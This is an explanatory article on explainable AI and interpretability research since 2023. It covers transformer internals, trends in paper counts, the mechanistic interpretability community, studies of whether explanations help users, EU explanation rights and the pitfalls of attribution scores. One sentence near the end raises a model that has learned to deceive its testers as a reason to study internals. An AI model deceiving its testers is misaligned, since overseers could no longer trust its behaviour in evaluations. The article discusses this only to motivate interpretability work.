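# Explainable AI after 2023: what happened to the research, and why the internals of large language models remain hard to visualise

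## What would it mean to see inside a language model?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand how an AI model behaves and why it produced a particular output. Much of the early work was on models that classify things, such as photographs by the object in them. Much of the research now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one small piece at a time. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every number stored in it and record every number it computes while producing an answer. So far, researchers can use only a small part of those numbers to explain why the model wrote what it did.

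Many writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how the system works inside. People who work on language models mostly call the study of internals "interpretability". "Mechanistic interpretability" is the more ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer the computation, roughly as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

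### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) compared it with a list of three if-then rules, short enough for a judge to read in full, that use only age and the number of past crimes. She reported that the list is equally accurate.

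A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody produces after training, for a model that nobody built to be readable. The danger is that such an explanation can match the model's outputs well and still misdescribe the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so a linear fit could pick up race even if the tool never uses it. (Rudin's claim is only that this is entirely possible. The formula is secret.)

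The ProPublica model may have lacked faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model it explains computes. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. That seems right, but no useful summary could meet that standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no property.

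Rudin advised using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. This advice is strongest for high-stakes decisions based on data with meaningful columns, such as age or prior arrests. Raw text has no such columns, and a language model's billions of parameters are set by an automatic training process that isn't designed to make them readable. Nearly all explanations of large language models are therefore post-hoc.

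### Where the agenda came from

The best-known tools of XAI are older than ChatGPT, and their inventors tested them mostly on classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. For a given photograph and class, they calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would change the class score, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. They also started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise the score for a chosen class, such as a breed of dog. This was an early form of feature visualisation, which creates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network.

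LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It takes one input, makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The few words with the largest weights are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. ("Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.) *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, and introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley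 values from game theory to score each input feature.

The name "explainable AI" owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a four-year programme under that title in May 2017. In 2019, Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more explainable features; others trained models with a readable structure, or inferred an approximate readable model from a black box's behaviour, as LIME does. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to follow up, who might ask "Why did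 you do that?" or "When can I trust you?" DARPA wanted to measure success by testing whether explanations improved people's decisions and their understanding of the system. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, the planned final product was a library of software modules for future developers. The programme ended in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

"Why did you do that?" covers several different requests, and a method that meets one of them may be useless for another.

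- **Which part of the input mattered?** Feature attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, give each word or pixel a score for its contribution to the output.
- **What does a given component respond to?** Researchers synthesise an input that activates it strongly, or collect the real texts and images that do.
- **What does the model's internal state contain at a given moment?** Probes (small classifiers fitted to the internal numbers) test for one chosen thing, while sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary) and read-outs in words try to list what is there.
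- **How do the parts compute the answer?** Circuit analysis looks for a set of connected components that together carry out a task.

Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two attention maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Each marks the region of the image that mattered but doesn't show what the network did with it.

### One prompt through a transformer

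Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "Baseball is played with a bat and a", a competent model should give "ball" a high probability. A researcher would have to measure which components matter most for this prompt, but the model follows the same steps for any text.

The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or word fragments. Common words usually get a token each. Other words are split into several tokens, not always where a linguist would divide them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has an identifying number, under which the model stores a learned list of numbers called the token's embedding. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google DeepMind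 released in March 2025, this list is 5,376 numbers long, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025).

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

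$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the contribution of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Each layer adds both contributions to the stream, so after the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, the stream is the embedding plus 124 contributions. A late layer can use what an early one added, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel.

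An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input. The 5,376 numbers in the stream at "bat" are an activation. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, where a direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions rather than to single numbers. If "this is about sport" has a direction, a sentence about sport shifts many of the 5,376 numbers, each perhaps by only a little.

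Attention heads move information between positions. At "bat", a head computes one short list of numbers from the stream there (the query), and two more from the stream at "bat" and at every earlier position (a key and a value for each). It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and a function, the softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the average of the values with those weights and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the stream at "bat". For all positions at once, the weighted average is

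$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a query. Keller and Eisenmann use this very word as their example. The embedding of "bat" might include features of both the animal and the sport, and if "baseball" occurs earlier in the text, attention may leave only the sporting ones. In a later layer, another head could carry "bat" on to the final "a", where the model has to make its prediction.

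MLP layers work on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates their role with a bridge: once attention heads have brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to the same position, an MLP can combine the two into something that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. (Some writers apply the word to any single number in any activation, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), for one, keeps to the MLP's hidden units.) In models of Gemma's type the layer computes

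$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}^{\top}\left(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\right)$$

Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, passes the first through a curve $\sigma$ that brings strongly negative values close to zero, and multiplies the result by the second. The product is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron's effect on the stream is this activation times a fixed list of 5,376 numbers, so each neuron writes along its own fixed direction, sometimes strongly and often hardly at all.

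After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "ball", appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

If a researcher suspects that one head carried "bat" to the final position, the standard test is ablation. The researcher switches the head off, or replaces its output with its average over other texts, and measures how far the probability of "ball" falls. A large fall is evidence that the prediction depended on the head, but a small fall is harder to interpret because the head may be irrelevant or a second head may be carrying the same information.

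### Having all the numbers

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, or 1,333,248 neurons in total. The layer and neuron counts come from Ji's listing. The attention and MLP matrices in that listing contain 25.6 billion parameters, which matches the total that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for the language model without its embeddings. Every neuron produces a new activation at every token. Each layer also has 32 attention heads, according to a configuration file in a user's post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of a token with itself or an earlier token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) therefore produces the following.

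| Kind of number | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron activations | 62 × 21,504 × 1,000 | 1.33 billion |
| Attention weights | 62 × 32 × 500,500 | 993 million |
| Residual stream, after each layer | 62 × 5,376 × 1,000 | 333 million |

Reading the neuron activations for this one prompt at one per second would take 42 years, and Gemma 3 is neither new nor large. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, although the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, uses only 49 billion of them for any one token.

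Size is only part of the difficulty. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand a language model's hardware, the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and the training objective, but still fail to predict what the model will be able to do. People lack an intermediate level of description, which would explain the procedure those multiplications carry out when the model solves a particular problem. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann concluded that existing methods provide such descriptions only for a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

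The numbers also have no labels. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, but it doesn't attach a meaning to, say, the 14,002nd neuron of layer 30. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

Even with perfect labels, a list of a billion items would explain nothing to a human reader. Ribeiro and colleagues made this point about far smaller models: if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to comprehend it, even with every weight open to inspection. They wrote the trade-off into LIME's definition of an explanation,

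$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $g$ is a candidate explanation of the model $f$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unfaithful $g$ is to $f$ on inputs close to $x$ (the weighting $\pi_x$ defines "close"), and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. Ribeiro and colleagues had scores for input words in mind, but the same tension applies to internals. A full recording of the activations leaves nothing out and is hopelessly long, while "the model noticed the word baseball" is short and may be false.

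A short, accurate statement about a model's internals may still not explain how the model works. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler recorded activations from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, as it processed true and false statements. A linear classifier fitted to the activations of layer 12, after some further processing, sorted a test set of unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann infer that the model is already determining the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. They may be right, but the result shows only that a classifier can find this information in the activations. To test whether the later layers use it, researchers would have to remove the direction the classifier relies on from the activations, run the model again and see whether its answers change.

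## Did explainable-AI research decline after 2023?

The volume of explainable AI (XAI) research did not peak in 2023, contrary to the popular view that it did so when large language models took over AI research. The topics did change, and there is still little evidence that explanations help the people who receive them. By early 2026, many people were dismissing the field. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote critics who call it "in trouble" or already "dead", and themselves argue for moving beyond post-hoc explanation.

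### Counting papers

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, in spring 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers that five large AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Software extracted topic keywords from the papers' titles and author-supplied keywords.

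| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence", Web of Science | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | – |
| "Mechanistic interpretability", Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| "Mechanistic interpretability", five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| All papers, five conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |

XAI papers in Web of Science rose by 36% in 2023 and by another 54% in 2024. A rising count can hide a falling share, because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. For mechanistic interpretability the share rose too: about one conference paper in 932 had the keyword in 2023, and one in 198 in 2025. The plain keyword "interpretability" also gained ground. In its best year between 2023 and 2025 it appeared on 4.4 times as many papers as in 2022, while the conferences grew at most 2.3 times. (Khanbayov and Kurban don't give the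 year, so this keyword alone can't rule out an early peak.)

Khanbayov and Kurban also expect 300 to 500 mechanistic interpretability papers a year by 2027. That forecast deserves little weight, because only 27% of the topics their method flagged as rising in a test on past data went on to triple.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,097 papers from 2025 in the Scopus database that mention both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. This count is much broader than the Web of Science series and includes papers that mention interpretability only in passing, so it can't be used to extend that series.

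Some of the growth probably comes from other fields adopting existing tools. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, found exponential growth in medical XAI papers up to 2022. A paper in which a radiology group runs SHAP on its classifier counts as XAI research, but it probably doesn't help anyone explain a language model.

### What keyword searches miss

Jacovi tried to collect the whole XAI literature up to December 2022 and found 5,199 papers. His initial search, for 20 keywords and phrases, found 3,101 of them, or 60%. He found the rest through other people's reading lists and by following citations. A search for a single phrase, like those in the table, presumably misses a larger share.

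Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" missed relevant papers and returned irrelevant ones. Many researchers who study the internals of models don't use the term, while biologists and physicians use similar words for something else. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the hits were papers on mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a study of brain tumours.

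A larger gap is that much of this work never reached a journal or a conference. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Researchers rarely posted even preprints. Anthropic published some of the most influential reports on its own website. Web of Science's count of nine papers for 2023 is therefore a poor measure of how much work people did that year.

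This gap also distorts the trend. If researchers who used to write forum posts began submitting to conferences around 2023, the counts would rise even if the amount of research stayed the same. That shift probably doesn't account for all of the growth from 13 papers to 100, but nobody has measured its share.

### What the papers are about

A better test would start from a wider set of words and then check what each paper studies. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, came close to this. They took papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each paper was mainly about explaining machine-learning models, and 617 papers passed. The model then answered a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims to do. (Moshkovitz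 and colleagues give the period as 2023–2024, but their ICLR papers come from the 2024 and 2025 conferences.)

The published percentages imply about 244 papers from the earlier year of each conference and 370 from the later one. These are 3.3% and 3.6% of all accepted papers, based on Khanbayov and Kurban's totals for the same conferences. The calculation mixes two datasets, so the small rise may not mean much, but it is hard to reconcile with a decline.

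About 31% of the papers were on concept-based explanations, which look in a model's activations for concepts that people would recognise. This topic includes sparse autoencoders. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19% of the papers and feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, for 18%. A paper could count under several topics, and many papers on sparse autoencoders probably did. These percentages are averages, and the shares varied somewhat from year to year.

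| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Feature attribution | Concept-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18% to 23% | 18% to 11% | 32% to 33% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 8% to 17% | 24% to 25% | 34% to 26% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 20% to 30% | 15% to 15% | 28% to 34% |

The mechanistic share rose at all three conferences, while the attribution share fell only at NeurIPS. Some of these percentages are based on very few papers. The 8% at ICML 2023 is three papers out of 38. Across the three conferences, the percentages correspond to an increase from roughly 41 to 92 mechanistic papers between the earlier year and the later one, and from roughly 44 to 59 attribution papers. Attribution research therefore grew too, but it lost share because other work grew faster.

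The choice between attribution and mechanistic methods depends more on the kind of model studied than on the year. As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to 108 papers from ACL 2025, a language conference, and 79 from CVPR 2025, a vision conference. At ACL, 27% of the papers were mechanistic and 9% were about attribution. At CVPR, the figures were 8% and 23%. Attribution is still common in research on image models, which it developed alongside. People who study language models have mostly turned to internals, and the technical faults of attribution scores on such models are probably one reason.

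### Two communities and one label

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 in work on image models. It distinguished tracing circuits, a new research programme in computer vision, from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust.

This kind of work was much less new in language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had been analysing what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. They fitted probes, studied attention patterns and looked for individual neurons that track sentiment or syntax. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop for this work in 2018, and ACL gave the subject its own track in 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers in the interpretability tracks of ACL and its sister conference EMNLP in 2020, and 160 in 2023. No other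 track that existed in both years grew faster.

Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched from image models to language models. From then on, two communities studied the same kind of model with similar methods but barely talked to each other. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. They often joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Some argued against publishing their findings, which they thought could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

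When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, the older community complained that they were rediscovering known results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper ignored about five years of directly relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Attempts to draw a technical boundary didn't go well. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic. (Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see what changes.) But the guide didn't count ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, which relies on activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that people now use "mechanistic" in four ways:

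- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside the model. An example is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying what followed it.
- **Broad technical:** any research on a model's weights or activations, whether or not it tests causes.
- **Narrow cultural:** anything by people who came in through the newer community.
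- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The strictest version of the causal definition requires a complete path from input to output. Even the work on induction heads doesn't meet it, because it explains how the model copies the "B" but not how it recognises that the text is a repeating pattern.

The broad cultural use arose because the newer community brought money, students and attention, so researchers who had been doing similar work for years began to call it mechanistic. Some of the growth in "mechanistic interpretability" must therefore be relabelling, which is another reason to be careful with the counts. The 20 questions don't solve this problem, because they classify papers by their stated topic.

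The two groups have since moved closer together. Researchers from the older community speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and the newer community has adopted gradient-based attribution, the kind of method its name was meant to distinguish it from. Readers can now infer little about a paper's method from either label. Someone who searches for "explainable AI" could easily think the field was shrinking, partly because much of the recent work on language models goes by another name.

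### Many methods, few tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote their paper because they doubt that the volume of research has brought progress. Suraj Srinivas, one of the lead authors, traces the paper to "XAI in Action", a workshop he co-organised at NeurIPS 2023. Srinivas (2026) recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the organisers asked for practical applications and received surprisingly few. His favourite used XAI to improve the manufacture of solar cells. He writes that he isn't sure whether XAI tools let people do anything new that would otherwise be hard.

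The 617 papers fit this impression. In 77%, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, although about 20% emphasised theory. About 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, but only 11% included a study with human users.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model's answers by hand on 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and agreed with 22 of them (88%). A 12% error rate doesn't undermine the 77% figure, but it matters more for the two 11% figures, which are about as large as the error rate. The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, but a model that consistently misread the question would also give stable answers. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

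The rest of the evidence comes from a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. The main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project.

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
| --- | --- |
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Used concept-based explanations | 29.4% |
| Used mechanistic interpretability | 11.8% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
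| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Did not evaluate whether explanations were correct | 23.5% |
| Found that the method helped moderately or significantly | 76.5% |

Attribution accounts for less than a fifth of the conference papers, but more than two thirds of the respondents had used it, while four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability. The 24 attribution users named 16 different techniques, which suggests that no standard choice has emerged. It's a little odd that three quarters of the respondents found the explanations helpful when nearly half didn't know how to tell a good one from a bad one.

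This group of 34 is small and unrepresentative. About 71% worked in academia and only 18% in industry, so the survey gives little idea of what companies do. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood. The comparison group was nine respondents who used only readable models, which need no separate explanation that could misrepresent what the model does. Three of them still said that they didn't know how to check an explanation. Perhaps some people took the question to be about usefulness.

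Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what they are trying to explain, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test explanations on real tasks with real users.

One objection is that the field is too young. If many existing methods are broken, building theory on them would be a waste. The reply is that researchers can lay foundations without proving theorems about today's methods, by first agreeing on goals and tests and then using them to judge later methods.

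Another objection is that quick, informal work can help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this but think the field would waste more effort in the long run without foundations. They don't offer much evidence for that judgement.

A stronger objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it, so XAI could do the same. They reply that deep learning researchers could check whether a new image classifier made fewer mistakes on a standard test set, so the useful techniques survived. XAI has no equivalent test, and a new method can become popular without being any better than the old one. This seems right, and it implies that a good test is the most urgent foundation for XAI, ahead of a good definition.

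They criticise only methods that are supposed to help somebody, and exempt research on internals whose main purpose is to understand deep learning scientifically. This exemption could cover much of mechanistic interpretability, except where researchers say that their work will make AI safer.

Language-model researchers use the results of interpretability research. In 2024, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language research, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability themselves. Only nine said that interpretability research had no effect on their work. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than those who didn't. A common complaint was that the findings rarely show how to build a better model.

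### Do explanations improve decisions?

DARPA's original standard was whether explanations help people decide, and the experimental results on this are discouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a single trial that randomly assigns explanations, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Most of the systems were also older than today's chatbots.

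*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial of that kind, in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses, some of which were wrong. People relied more on responses that came with an explanation, whether the responses were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The explanations were the model's own supporting text, which needn't reflect how it reached the answer, so the experiment doesn't test attribution maps or circuits. But it does show that an explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping people spot the wrong ones, and any kind of explanation could share that danger.

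Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that, for most users, opening the black box was the wrong goal from the start. In February 2023, a high-school student related to Ehsan asked whether he could use ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he and Riedl had written. The summary was fluent, but it gave the wrong authors and added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had only two. Ehsan almost missed the added dimension, even though he had co-written the paper. It's hard to see what the student could have done with an explanation of what makes neuron 2142 activate.

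Their alternative is to explain the system of people and software around the model. They describe three ways of doing so.

**Social transparency** means showing users what their colleagues did with an AI's earlier recommendations, and why. In Ehsan and Riedl's example, a salesman follows an AI's suggested price and loses the client, even though the tool had correctly listed the factors behind its suggestion. It would have helped him more to know that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected its recommendations, or that a director had recently sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl report that in a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, such context helped people judge how far to trust the system.

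**Scrutability** lets users probe the model from outside. Software breaks a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets these wrong, its answer to the original question is suspect.

**Seamful design** shows users where a system is likely to fail, such as in South Asia when its training data came from North America.

All three can work without access to the model's internals, which is an advantage with commercial chatbots. They work less well for failures that nobody has seen before, because a record of what colleagues did won't reveal a kind of mistake that no colleague has caught. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned to deceive its testers may well need to look inside it. Ehsan and Riedl's argument is convincing for a student with homework, but it gives that developer little reason to stop studying the internals.

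Afroogh and colleagues make a similar distinction, despite their paper's title. They object to post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, and would replace them with tests in which experts in the relevant field verify a system's outputs. They still consider technical analysis of models legitimate in its own right. Much of the talk of XAI's death is about whether users have received what they were promised, which counts of papers can't show.

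### What European law requires

Lawmakers have also promised users some explanation. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, treats explainability as a legal obligation and credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with a "right to explanation". The GDPR's articles are worded more modestly. They say that when a fully automated system makes a significant decision about someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain intelligibly how it had used the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

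Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions involving a high-risk AI system, for example in hiring or lending. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

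Neither law requires anyone to reverse-engineer a model. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications would have to explain its decision in terms the applicant can follow, which a map of the model's circuits wouldn't do. The law doesn't seem to drive people to use XAI either. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of the 34 respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal.

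## Why do attribution scores mislead on language models?

Feature attribution scores are easy to display, with words that raised the output in one colour and words that lowered it in another. This probably helps to explain why so many of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had used feature attribution. But "how much this word contributed" has several reasonable definitions, which give different numbers, and the user may be asking a different question. All of this was already true of image classifiers. With language models, the scores also require more computation, are harder to define, and omit much of what determines the output.

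### Two scores for "not bad"

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a review from −1 to +1. In this invented example, it gives 0 to an empty review, −0.2 to "not" alone, −0.8 to "bad" alone, and +0.4 to "not bad". How much did each word contribute to the +0.4?

The simplest method is leave-one-out. It deletes a word, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{LOO}} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

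where $N$ is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only the words in $S$. Without "not" the output is −0.8, so "not" scores 0.4 − (−0.8) = +1.2. Without "bad" the output is −0.2, so "bad" scores +0.6. These add up to +1.8, far more than the +0.4 they are supposed to explain, because leave-one-out credits each word with the whole of their joint effect.

Shapley values avoid this double counting. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For text, the method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each word causes:

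$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. With two words there are two orders, and a word's leave-one-out score is the change it causes when added second.

| Word | Change when added first | Change when added second (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
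| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| "bad" | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | −1.0 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

The two methods give "bad" opposite signs because they measure different things, and neither result is a mistake. Leave-one-out measures how the sentiment score changes when a word is deleted from the review. Deleting "bad" lowers the score from +0.4 to −0.2. Shapley values divide the +0.4 among the words, giving equal weight to every order in which the words could be added. A user who takes the Shapley value of −0.1 to mean that the review would be more positive without "bad" is wrong, because Shapley values don't measure the effect of deleting a word from the full review.

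Shapley values are popular because they come with guarantees, which *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines for language models. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and for no text, two words that always have the same effect get the same score, and a word that never changes the output gets zero. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by deleting it, breaks only the rule about the sum, but it can also give low scores to words that make the same point. If a review calls a film "terrible" and "awful", deleting either word may change almost nothing, so both score close to zero, even though the model would change its verdict if both were missing.

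### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Anyone with access to the inside of the model can use gradients instead of deleting words. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input number changes slightly. It can be close to zero for an input that matters, for example when the model is already so confident that a small change makes no difference. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which is supposed to represent missing information, to the actual input $x$:

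$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a language model the inputs $x_i$ are the numbers in the tokens' embeddings, and the software can add up the scores of all the numbers that belong to one token.

To apply this to "not bad", imagine that each word can be partly present, with $a$ for "not" and $b$ for "bad" running from 0 to 1. The simplest formula that matches all four outputs is

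$$f(a,b) = -0.2a - 0.8b + 1.4ab$$

At the full review, the gradient is +1.2 for "not" and +0.6 for "bad", the same as leave-one-out. Averaged along the line from the empty review, it is +0.5 and −0.1, the same as the Shapley values. (The match is exact because the formula is so simple. On a real network the methods usually differ.)

If the baseline is instead "not" alone, only "bad" changes along the line, so it gets the entire difference of +0.6 and "not" gets zero. The score for "bad" has gone from −0.1 to +0.6, although the model and the review are the same. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, which is questionable but familiar. Text has no obvious equivalent. An embedding of zeros isn't the embedding of any word, and an empty prompt, which Naudot and colleagues use, is still a valid input that the model responds to.

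### Evidence from older models

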